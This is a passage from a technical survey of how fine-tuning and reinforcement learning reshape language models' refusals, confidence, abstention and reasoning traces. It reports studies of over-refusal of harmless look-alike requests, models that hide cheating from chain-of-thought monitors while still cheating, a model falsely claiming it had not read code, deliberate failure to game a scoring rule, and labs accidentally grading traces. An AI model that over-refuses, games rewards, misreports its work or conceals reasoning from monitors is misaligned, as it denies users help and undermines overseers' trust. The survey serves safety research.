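| Fixations as a loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% |

The model learned to point roughly where people look when trained with real fixations but not with shuffled ones, yet its accuracy was the same in both cases. Requiring a step for every point therefore seems to have prevented the improvement seen with traces without gaze, whether or not the points were relevant. Those traces raised accuracy by almost nine points from the original model's 55.5 percent. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, traces with a step for every fixation lowered accuracy from 40.9 to 36.6 percent.

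The number of writing stages confounds this comparison. The large model wrote the every-fixation traces in three stages, first describing each point and then its relevance, but wrote the traces without gaze in one stage. The extra stages probably explain little of the difference in accuracy, because the large model also used them to write the traces with selected fixations, and training on those traces gave accuracy only 1.4 points lower than training on the traces without gaze.

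When the large model could use fixations loosely, their content mattered a little more, and shuffling them lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 63.4 percent. The published error bars cover repeated tests of the same trained model, not repeated training runs, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) then recovered much of the lost accuracy. The reward was for right answers and the required format, with no gaze data and no KL anchor. The every-fixation model gained 9.4 points and the model without gaze gained 4.6, which narrowed the gap between them from 8.3 points to 3.5. The gap disappeared on visual search, but on counting the every-fixation model still scored 65.7 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for the model without gaze. RL on the original model, without imitation first, reached 66.7 percent overall, which was higher than the every-fixation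 model's score after RL.

Some habits from the imitated traces also persisted after RL. The every-fixation model's rate of going back over earlier observations was 55 percentage points higher than the original model's, and Sarch and colleagues report that this often led to confusion and loops. The loose-guide model and the model without gaze had the same accuracy after RL, but they reasoned differently. Compared with the original model, the rate of checking results was 6.6 points lower for the loose-guide model and 25.7 points higher for the model without gaze. The loose-guide model also more often made a correct claim and pointed to the right place for it (74.9 against 70.5 percent).

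### Reflections before a refusal

The same method can teach a model to consider a request before refusing it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs, each refusal followed a short reflection on the request, written either by GPT-4 or by the model itself before training. The control runs used the refusals without reflections.

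The control version of Llama-2-7B refused a request to explain how to kill a Python process. The version trained with reflections first described the request as a programming operation and then answered it. When only half of the safety examples had reflections, the model advised against killing the process and suggested finding the cause of the problem instead.

The rates on XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts are enough to calculate sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c), if every reply to a harmful prompt that a safety classifier didn't flag counts as a refusal:

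| Model and safety examples | Harmful requests refused | Look-alikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refusals alone | 98% | 26% | 2.70 | −0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, its own reflections | 97% | 21% | 2.69 | −0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, GPT-4's reflections | 97% | 8% | 3.29 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B, refusals alone | 83% | 11% | 2.18 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4's reflections | 80% | 9% | 2.18 | 0.25 |

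Training on GPT-4's reflections made Llama-2-7B better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Training on its own reflections only made it less likely to refuse. In Gemma-2-2B, even training on GPT-4's reflections only shifted the refusal threshold.

Each value of d' is rough, because it falls by about 0.27 when the share of harmful requests answered rises from 1 to 2 percent. The pattern across models is more reliable. GPT-4's reflections raised d' in 14 of the 15 models, with a median increase of about 0.6. Llama-2-70B had the largest increase, about 1.4, as its refusals of look-alikes fell from 36 to 4 percent and its rate of harmful answers stayed at zero. The models' own reflections reduced refusals of look-alikes in all 15 models but raised d' in only seven.

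Si and colleagues attribute the advantage of GPT-4's reflections to its greater ability, but those reflections also differed in content from the base models'. The example given to GPT-4 explained why a request was a problem and led into the refusal, while the examples given to the base models only restated harmless requests. GPT-4's reflections may have helped because they contained reasons. Comparing both kinds of reflection from the same writer would settle this.

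Models can get part of the benefit without training. When Si and colleagues told existing chat models to explain each request before answering it, Llama-2-7B answered 94 percent of the look-alikes instead of 84 percent, and the first 7-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 68 percent instead of 52. Training on GPT-4's reflections raised the share of OR-Bench's harder look-alikes that Llama-3.1-70B answered from 29 to 46 percent, but the model still refused more than half.

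### The refusal statement and the explanation

A typical refusal in a safety dataset opens with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explains what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026) tested the two parts separately. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests. In this study, the chosen reasoning is the reply itself rather than a trace before it.

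| Model and safety replies | AdvBench (harmful) refused | XSTest look-alikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement and explanation | 98% | 61% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement only | 97% | 52% | 1.83 | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 98% | 29% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
| Mistral-7B, statement and explanation | 99% | 51% | 2.30 | −1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 96% | 25% | 2.43 | −0.54 |
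| Qwen2.5-7B, statement and explanation | 98% | 63% | 1.72 | −1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explanation only | 97% | 35% | 2.27 | −0.75 |

The judge model applied a stricter rule to look-alikes, counting partial help as refusal, so these values of d' and c are probably too low. Comparisons between training runs are more reliable.

Leaving out the statement roughly halved over-refusal in all three models in the table. The researchers conclude that the statement makes it harder for models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The d' values on these two test sets support this for Llama and Qwen, but most of the change in Mistral was in the threshold. On another pair of test sets, MaliciousInstruct and OKTest, d' rose again in Qwen but stayed at about 1.8 in Llama and fell from 2.70 to 2.29 in Mistral. Training on explanations alone therefore reliably reduces over-refusal, but it doesn't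 always improve discrimination.

Much of the damage came from the fixed opening rather than the refusal wording. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, Llama answered only 44 percent of the XSTest look-alikes, compared with 71 percent after training on explanations alone and 39 percent with the refusal statement. The neutral opening had a smaller effect on Qwen, which answered 54 percent, compared with 65 percent after training on explanations alone and 37 percent with the refusal statement.

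A likely reason is that the fixed opening appeared only in the safety examples. The model can learn to begin with it whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and then explain why the request is wrong. The researchers measured how uncertain Llama was about its first token on XSTest look-alikes. After training on explanations alone, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.3 equally likely tokens. Adding the refusal statement reduced this to 1.3, so the model was often nearly certain how to begin.

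The model can link the statement to a single word. When the researchers added it only to replies to requests containing "shoot", about a fifth of the safety examples, Llama answered 72 percent of harmless prompts containing the word, down from 88 percent. The rate hardly changed for harmless prompts about killing, stealing or drugs. When they repeated the experiment with "kill", the rate fell only from 82 to 76 percent, a difference of three prompts out of 50.

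Developers who want to keep an explicit refusal statement can move it to the end of the reply. Llama answered 60 percent of the XSTest look-alikes when the statement came at the end, and 55 percent when it came at the beginning in 15 different wordings. Explanations that named the requested action helped more than general ones (80 versus 66 percent). One-sentence explanations, which were about as long as the refusal statements, preserved most of the benefit, so length doesn't explain the results.

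Training on explanations alone also turns explicit refusals into soft ones. When asked how to blow up a house, the trained Llama warned that this is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home.

### Separating safe and unsafe readings

The training examples described so far explain only why a request is harmful. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 16,000 prompts that look harmful but have a harmless reading. Each training reply describes a safe and an unsafe reading, answers the safe one, and explains the concern about the unsafe one. One version of the dataset has ordinary replies, and another has reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 before the replies. The researchers fine-tuned several base models on 1,300 of these examples mixed with 12,000 general ones.

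The effect depended on what the general examples had taught. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Training data | AdvBench, safe replies | Sorry-Bench, safe replies | OR-Bench, useful replies | FalseReject test set, useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 100% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary instructions and FalseReject | 100% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning traces | 17.1% | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
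| Reasoning traces and FalseReject | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

AdvBench and Sorry-Bench contain harmful requests, and the other two sets contain harmless requests that resemble them. The model trained on ordinary instructions refused too much, and training on FalseReject examples made it more helpful. The model trained on general reasoning traces had the opposite problem of answering almost everything, and the same kind of example made it safer.

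It is less clear that the models learned to tell the two kinds of request apart, because the scoring counts safe partial help as a success on both. A model that answered every prompt with some safe information and a warning would score 100 percent on all four sets. The training replies teach something close to this pattern. Because the same reply can succeed on both kinds of request, the scores also can't give a meaningful d' or c.

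The FalseReject test set also comes from the same source as the training data, so scores on it are probably too high. The model trained on ordinary instructions gained 41 points on that set but only 20 on OR-Bench.

### When training on reasoning weakens refusals

The model trained only on general reasoning traces began as a base model, so it may never have learned to refuse reliably. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead started with eight post-trained models and fine-tuned them on mathematics problems with worked solutions. It then measured how often the models gave harmful replies to the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI.

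After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that share rose by about five percentage points on average. It rose by 14.2 points in Mixtral-8x7B, 11.3 in Mistral-7B and 8.7 in Qwen3-4B, but changed by less than one point in four of the models. As a control, the researchers used the same problem texts to train the models to copy earlier text, which needed no reasoning. This changed the average by only −0.05 points, so exposure to mathematical text doesn't explain the rise.

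The style of reasoning mattered a lot. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit longer GSM8K traces into two versions. One contained shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, relying on familiar options or following only part of the instructions, and the other had these shortcuts removed. The traces were similar in length, contained nothing harmful and didn't lead to wrong answers.

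| Model | Change in harmful replies, shortcuts removed | Change in harmful replies, shortcuts included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.7 points | +22.2 points |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.8 points | +21.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 points | +7.7 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.2 points | +36.0 points |
| Average of all eight models | +1.8 points | +14.9 points |

Training on traces with shortcuts led to more harmful replies than training on traces without them in seven of the eight models. So training on reasoning doesn't have to weaken refusals, and a developer can reduce the risk by checking the reasoning in the traces as well as the answers. This check may not be enough on its own, because Mixtral became much more harmful even with the shortcuts removed.

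Yan and colleagues propose that refusal and mathematical reasoning depend partly on the same neurons, so training one disturbs the other. They found neurons that were more active when a model refused a harmful request than when it answered a similar one. Switching these neurons off raised the share of harmful replies by 13.3 points and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the share of harmful replies by 2.2 points and mathematics accuracy by 7.3 points. These results fit the proposal, but neurons important for many tasks could produce the same pattern.

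They also built a measure that combines the fall in these neurons' activity on harmful requests with the rise in their activity on mathematics. Across eight checkpoints per model, this measure's correlation with the change in harmful replies averaged 0.65 over four models, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence. In Mistral-7B, the correlation for KL divergence was −0.80, so a low KL divergence would have been falsely reassuring.

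The published rates cover only harmful requests, so we can't tell from them whether the models became less sensitive to harm or shifted their threshold for refusing. In a related test on Qwen3-4B before any mathematics training, turning on the reasoning trace raised the share of harmful replies from 15.4 to 22.9 percent. The model's activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so the increase apparently didn't come from a failure to detect harm. If the mathematics-trained models' threshold shifted, they should also refuse fewer harmless requests that look harmful, which could be tested.

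## Rewarding or penalizing reasoning traces

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own reasoning traces instead of imitating prepared ones, and the reward determines which traces become more likely. A reward can change the traces even when it depends only on the final answer. Rewards for short reasoning or well-calibrated confidence can also change how often the model answers, abstains or refuses.

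### Direct and indirect pressure

For a prompt $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $y$, the RL loss has two parts with the same multiplier:

$$-A\log p_\theta(r\mid x)-A\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r)$$

An above-average reward makes the advantage $A$ positive, so both the trace and the answer become more likely, whichever of them earned it.

Training puts direct pressure on a trace when the reward depends on the trace itself, for example when a grader deducts a point for a plan to hard-code test results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such training may make traces less faithful to how a model reaches its decisions, but notes that it could also teach safer reasoning.

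Scoring answers puts indirect pressure on traces, even if the grader never sees them. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may also leave it out of its traces. The answer also depends on the trace. Suppose half of the traces mention a shortcut, and the answer mentions it 80 percent of the time after those traces and 20 percent of the time after the others. If an answer that mentions the shortcut loses one point, the average rewards are −0.8 and −0.2, and the average advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. Training therefore makes traces that don't mention the shortcut more likely.

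In RL, a KL penalty usually covers the reasoning trace as well as the output, so it can also put pressure on the trace. The reference model would rarely write down a plan to cheat, so the KL penalty discourages that text even when the task reward favors cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, saw a possible case in two runs where a model learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. The traces matched the model's behavior in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one. This result is preliminary, and the difference between the two runs could be chance.

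Penalizing bad content in reasoning traces can make the traces look clean without stopping the bad behavior, as OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Google measured signs of cheating in both solutions and traces during a small training run that was not part of any released model, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). When the reward could depend on the traces, signs of cheating in the solutions became about a quarter more common, while mentions of cheating in the traces became less common.

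Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the traces hidden from the reward, so scoring the traces probably caused the drop. The comparison doesn't cover the cheating itself, which might have increased under ordinary RL too.

### When the reward sees only the answer

One way to protect traces is to let graders see only the answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) tested this in three settings. In each, the reward was the sum of a task score and a penalty for something in the answer. The researchers also checked the traces for the same thing but did not train on the result. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

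- In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking program. The accepted answer was random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it from the program's code. The penalty was for using the word "verifier" or, in other runs, for talking about reading the code.
- In the polynomial task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor a derivative. The penalty was for writing out the derivative in expanded form, which the product rule makes unnecessary.
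- In the hint task, Qwen3-4B answered questions with a hint such as a professor's opinion. The correct answer was again random and only the hint gave it away. The penalty was for mentioning the hint.

In the terminal and hint tasks, the models kept using the code or the hint but mentioned it less often in their traces. In the polynomial task, however, the unwanted behavior was writing out the expanded derivative, so when the derivative disappeared from the traces, the behavior had stopped. That run shows that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons, but it doesn't show that the model concealed anything.

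The penalty can also affect task success and honesty. In an earlier version of the terminal task, described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 93.8 percent of attempts without a penalty and 82.6 percent with a penalty from a judge model. The penalty was meant to stop the model from talking about a behavior, but it taught the model to make false statements about that behavior. Most answers in the penalized runs claimed that the model couldn't see the code, although it had read the code in the same turn. No such claims appeared in the runs without the penalty.

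Longer training seemed to reduce the penalty's harm to task success. After 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000, one penalized run succeeded 87 percent of the time, and the code appeared even less often in its traces. Penalizing a single phrase instead of using a judge didn't lower task success.

Readers of the earlier version objected that the task forced the model to cheat, that the cheating required little reasoning, and that a small model may barely distinguish its trace from its answer. The effect could be weaker in larger models that separate the two more clearly.

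The later study tested a remedy for each kind of indirect pressure. The first remedy, called mind and face, uses two models with separate weights. One writes the trace and the other writes the answer, so training the answer model can't change the traces through shared weights.

The second remedy, reward targeting, deals with the answer's dependence on the trace. Let $g_r$ and $g_y$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the trace and the answer. With a task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ and a penalty term $R_{\text{pen}}$, the ordinary update is proportional to

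$$(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,(g_r+g_y)$$

Reward targeting removes the penalty from the trace's part:

$$R_{\text{task}}\,g_r+(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}})\,g_y$$

In the earlier example, the scores of −0.8 and −0.2 would then affect only the answers. The task reward would still shape the traces, so the model could learn to reason better.

Using both remedies in the terminal task removed the effect on the traces and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial task, using both restored most of the expanded derivatives at the same reward. In the hint task, the traces mentioned the hint about as often as without a penalty, but the training reward fell nearly to zero. Each remedy alone also preserved the mentions but reduced the reward somewhat. Because the reward combines the task score and the penalty, a lower reward could mean fewer right answers, more mentions of the hint in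 the answers, or both.

Mind and face also takes more computation than a single model. The researchers put the upper limit at twice as much, and their early unoptimized runs took 30 percent longer.

### Overconfidence and abstention

Most RL for reasoning gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence follows from this reward. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70 percent of some group of questions and its second choice is right on the other 30 percent. If the model picks between them at random, giving its first choice 70 percent of the time and its second choice 30 percent, its accuracy is 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). It earns the most reward by always giving its first choice, which raises accuracy to 70 percent. But it then assigns that choice a probability of 100 percent, so its confidence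 is 30 points too high.

Like the benchmarks mentioned earlier, this reward favors guessing over "I don't know", which earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile only when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer sets the decision threshold. With no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75 percent sure.

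The available comparisons fit this reasoning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning fine-tuning worsened abstention by an average of 24 percent, though across only two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs of reasoning models and their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models did better on questions they should decline than on those they should answer, though four of the pairs account for most of this difference. The reasoning models tended to do worse on questions they should decline, and wrote long traces on them.

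The paper attributes the difference to reasoning fine-tuning. But two released versions of a model can also differ in training data and other settings, so these pairs are weaker evidence than matched controls.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that reasoning models often detect that a question lacks necessary information and then answer anyway. A short instruction that allows abstention makes the same model abstain much more readily, even though it adds no facts about the question, so at least part of the problem is the model's threshold for answering. The method then trains the model to behave that way without the instruction, using a single unlabeled prompt. Because so little training data can move the threshold, developers should also count how often the trained model declines questions it could have answered.

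### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about its chances. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a Brier score. The confidence appears next to the answer, so the reward acts on the trace only indirectly, by favoring reasoning that leads to better estimates. For a stated confidence $q$ and an outcome $o$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

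$$R=o-(q-o)^2$$

A right answer with full confidence gets 1, a wrong answer with full confidence gets −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The first rises with $p$, so the model also gets a higher reward on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, the model receives an average reward of 0.64 for stating 80 percent confidence and 0.60 for stating full confidence.

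Not every score that rewards honest confidence has this second property. A logarithmic score adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest model then earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average, which is negative for any $p$ between zero and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so on hard questions the model gets a higher reward for failing on purpose.

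*Beyond Binary Rewards* shows, in a toy task with numbered options, that calibration results mean little without accuracy. The model trained with the logarithmic score chose an invalid option almost every time and reported zero confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00, but its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier reward had an accuracy of 34.4 percent, an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22.

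Even the better model's confidence carried little information about individual answers. If its confidence had been 34.4 percent on every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score about 0.226, almost the same as its actual score.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary RL worsened calibration on realistic tasks and the Brier reward improved it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that, before RL, three base models mostly stated a few high confidence values, with fewer than 5 percent of responses below 0.5. A calibration reward then lowered their ECE, but the models mostly shifted between those few values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

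On-policy RL learns from the model's own responses, so a model that nearly always states 90 or 95 percent confidence has little chance to learn when 40 percent would be correct. A developer should therefore check the AUROC of the stated confidence as well as its ECE.

The choice of reward can also bias a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Under the Brier reward, claiming 90 percent when the true chance is 70 percent lowers the expected reward by 0.04, the same as claiming 50 percent. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) places rewards on a spectrum by which error they penalize more. If a reward penalizes underconfidence more heavily, a model that is unsure of its chances gets more reward on average by overstating its confidence.

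*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that when a model is trained for accuracy and calibration together, the gradients of the two goals can conflict, and it proposes training them separately. Its calibration target is the share of right answers among several responses to the same prompt, which is a much steadier signal than whether a single answer is right. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 75 percent.

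### Rewards for shorter traces

Long traces cost money, so developers often reward models for reasoning briefly. In a simple version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts $\mu$. Another $n$ tokens of reasoning then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than $\mu n$. If $\mu$ is 0.0001, 2,000 more tokens have to raise that chance by more than 20 percentage points. The penalty therefore sets a threshold for continuing to reason, and the model should stop early on questions where further reasoning would help only a little.

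Rewarding shorter reasoning can help when a question has no answer, because reasoning longer then uses more compute without any benefit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that such a reward improved abstention. A length penalty alone doesn't guarantee this, since a guess can be as short as "I don't know". Developers have to count guesses and abstentions separately to see what changed.

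Shorter reasoning can also weaken other behavior. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) tested L1-Exact, a small model that RL had trained to write responses of a requested length. Each score is relative to the starting model, which has a score of 1:

| Test | Score of L1-Exact | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.90 | 655 | 643 |
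| MMLU-ProX (knowledge in many languages) | 0.89 | 863 | 1,003 |
| FaithEval (hallucination) | 0.78 | 1,125 | 395 |

On HarmBench, the responses were almost as long as before, so less reasoning on the test can't explain the lower score. The training must have changed the model in some other way. On FaithEval, the responses were about a third as long, so either the shorter reasoning or another effect of the training could be responsible.

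The loss isn't inevitable. The same researchers used DPO to train three models to prefer concise, high-quality responses. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the HarmBench score improved and the multilingual and hallucination results held steady. But one of the trained models wrote longer traces on two sets of competition mathematics problems, so this training didn't push for brevity the way a strict length reward does. The experiment also can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the chosen examples. None of these tests measures calibration, so a developer would have to check it separately.

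OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so length pressure also affects how much a reader can learn from a trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) tried to restore what compression had removed by rewarding traces for how much information they carry about the model's own answer, without labels or a grader looking for bad content. Traces became easier to monitor in a model with compressed reasoning and in two models whose traces had become less informative in other ways.

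The training also made traces and answers more consistent. A model can do this by changing either its traces or its answers, so researchers should test the answers before and after training with this reward too.

### Traces exposed to rewards by mistake

Traces have sometimes unintentionally influenced rewards at the large developers. In an early case, disclosed in Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the training of Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor Sonnet 3.7 applied some pressure that "likely disincentivized" the models from revealing harmful information in their traces. The company had no strict policy against this but said it had moved away from it in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

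*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (Redwood Research, 2026) lists two technical errors, drawn from Anthropic's own reports, that exposed reasoning traces to the reward. The first affected fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. The second, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), affected about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage attributed to Anthropic in the comments on Redwood's article, the problem occurred in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

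Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, praised Anthropic for reporting the errors but called its processes inadequate. It estimated that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable check. One proposal was to inspect 100 random inputs to the reward. If 8 percent were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have only a 1 percent chance of catching an error that affects 0.01 percent of samples. An automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes is more promising for errors that small.

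OpenAI later found similar errors by scanning its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the responses in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI found that seeing the traces had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that its measure of how well traces reveal misbehavior stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company didn't repeat GPT-5.4 Thinking's training without the error, but it did so for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

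Redwood's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the error would otherwise have caused. The comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out a change in 1 percent of the scores, and a small change could matter over a very large training run. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 percent chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other concerning things.

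That harm is a concern that has not been measured. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 is likewise a judgment about the likely effect of training, and OpenAI's measurements cover the grader and the traces. Neither shows whether the errors changed how often the models refuse, abstain or give the right answer.

Training on answers may influence these traces more than the errors do. One Redwood author guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because training on answers also affects the traces. Later models can also acquire this tendency if developers train them on text from earlier models.

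### How well models control their traces

The harm from rewarding or penalizing traces depends partly on how well a model can control what it writes in them. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, 2026) measured this control with more than 13,000 tasks that combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. Current frontier models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1 percent, as The Decoder reported. The tested models followed such instructions much more often in their final answers, in 37.8 to 69.3 percent of cases.

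Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then broke it again. Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces, and longer reasoning reduced it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its trace increased control slightly. In one 7-billion-parameter model, RL on mathematics reduced control more than tenfold.

Training can also increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, fine-tuned open models on reasoning that followed instructions about the trace. In early results, the models also became meaningfully better at following instructions in OpenAI's test. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had unusually strong control, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

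In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of training at OpenAI and found that RL and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning traces. This doesn't contradict the tenfold drop, which came from one small model trained only on mathematics, but developers can't count on RL to keep control low.

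Wang and colleagues also measured how well models solve problems without writing a trace. Models that predicted text better after their initial training did better without a trace, and some changes in network design also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the LessWrong author draganover, collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. A model that needs its trace less can leave more out of it without losing accuracy, even if training never rewarded or penalized the trace.

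Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. Following an instruction to write in lowercase is different from hiding a harmful plan, and a model that can reason without a trace may not do so when it has one. Wang and colleagues still expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

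## Correcting a shift and choosing a checkpoint

A developer can repair some unwanted changes in a trained model's outputs without retraining it. Moving a decision threshold back can take as few as 50 labeled examples, and the developer can correct inflated confidence by fitting a single number. Neither repair restores a model's lost ability to tell two kinds of input apart, so the developer first has to find out what changed.

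### Finding out what changed

In the earlier refusal example, training lowered the criterion (c) from 0 to −0.68 and sensitivity (d') from 2.56 to 2.41. Moving the criterion back to zero would bring refusals to about 88.5 percent of harmful requests and 11.5 percent of harmless ones, close to the original 90 and 10 percent. The remaining gap of 1.5 points in each rate comes from the lower sensitivity, and no threshold can close both gaps. To refuse 90 percent of harmful requests, a developer would have to accept refusing about 13 percent of harmless ones.

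Zero is not always the best target. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, answering a harmful request costs $C_{\text{harm}}$ and refusing a harmless one costs $C_{\text{refuse}}$, the lowest average cost comes from

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{refuse}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{harm}}}$$

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and answering it is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. With a d' of 2.41, the best criterion is about 0.28. The model then refuses 82 percent of harmful requests and 7 percent of harmless ones.

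An apparent change in d' can also be an artifact. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of Qwen3-8B by about two units on a test of whether a question contains enough information to answer. The calculated d' rose by 0.72, but the AUROC of the model's answer probabilities fell by 0.012. The two groups of questions had different spreads, so moving the threshold alone changed the calculated d'. When the model provides a usable score, the developer should check the AUROC before concluding that sensitivity changed.

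If the AUROC did fall, a newly fitted probe can show whether the model still represents the difference between harmful prompts and look-alikes. If it does, further training on labeled examples may help, as may the loss Lu and colleagues used to push the two apart. If it doesn't, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a weaker internal loss. The developer should do the same if the model produces broken text, since that isn't a problem with the threshold or the model's confidence.

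### Resetting a threshold

The simplest case is a classifier that acts when its score passes a cutoff. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that did badly on a new kind of text. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.178. Two standard corrections fitted on the original kind of text raised it only to about 0.22. Fitting a separate temperature and cutoff for each category on 172 examples of the new text gave a score of 0.699 on the other 348. Changing the temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so the gain depended on the new cutoffs.

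A refusal cutoff that works for one model may not suit another. *RISA* (2026), which inspects a model's first reply and decides whether to change it, reports that a higher cutoff slightly reduced over-refusal but could weaken protection against harmful requests. It therefore sets the cutoff separately for each model.

For yes-or-no answers, the developer can add a constant to the log-odds of "Yes". A constant of 0.41 turns a 40 percent chance of "Yes" into 50 percent. Open-ended replies have no single answer token to adjust, but steering can shift them. Dong and colleagues chose the direction and strength of steering from 50 labeled examples of the target task:

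1. Measure c without steering, and change nothing if it is smaller than its estimated error.
2. Try several strengths in the direction that should move c toward zero.
3. Discard any strength that changes d' by more than a quarter.
4. Of the rest, use the one that brings c closest to zero.

They tested five models on five tasks. Always steering toward action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-task combinations and raised it in two. Under the rule, five combinations improved, one got worse and 19 didn't clearly change. A constant on the answer token, chosen the same way, improved five of 20 combinations and worsened none, so this simpler method is the better first choice where it applies.

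For refusals, I would tighten the third step.

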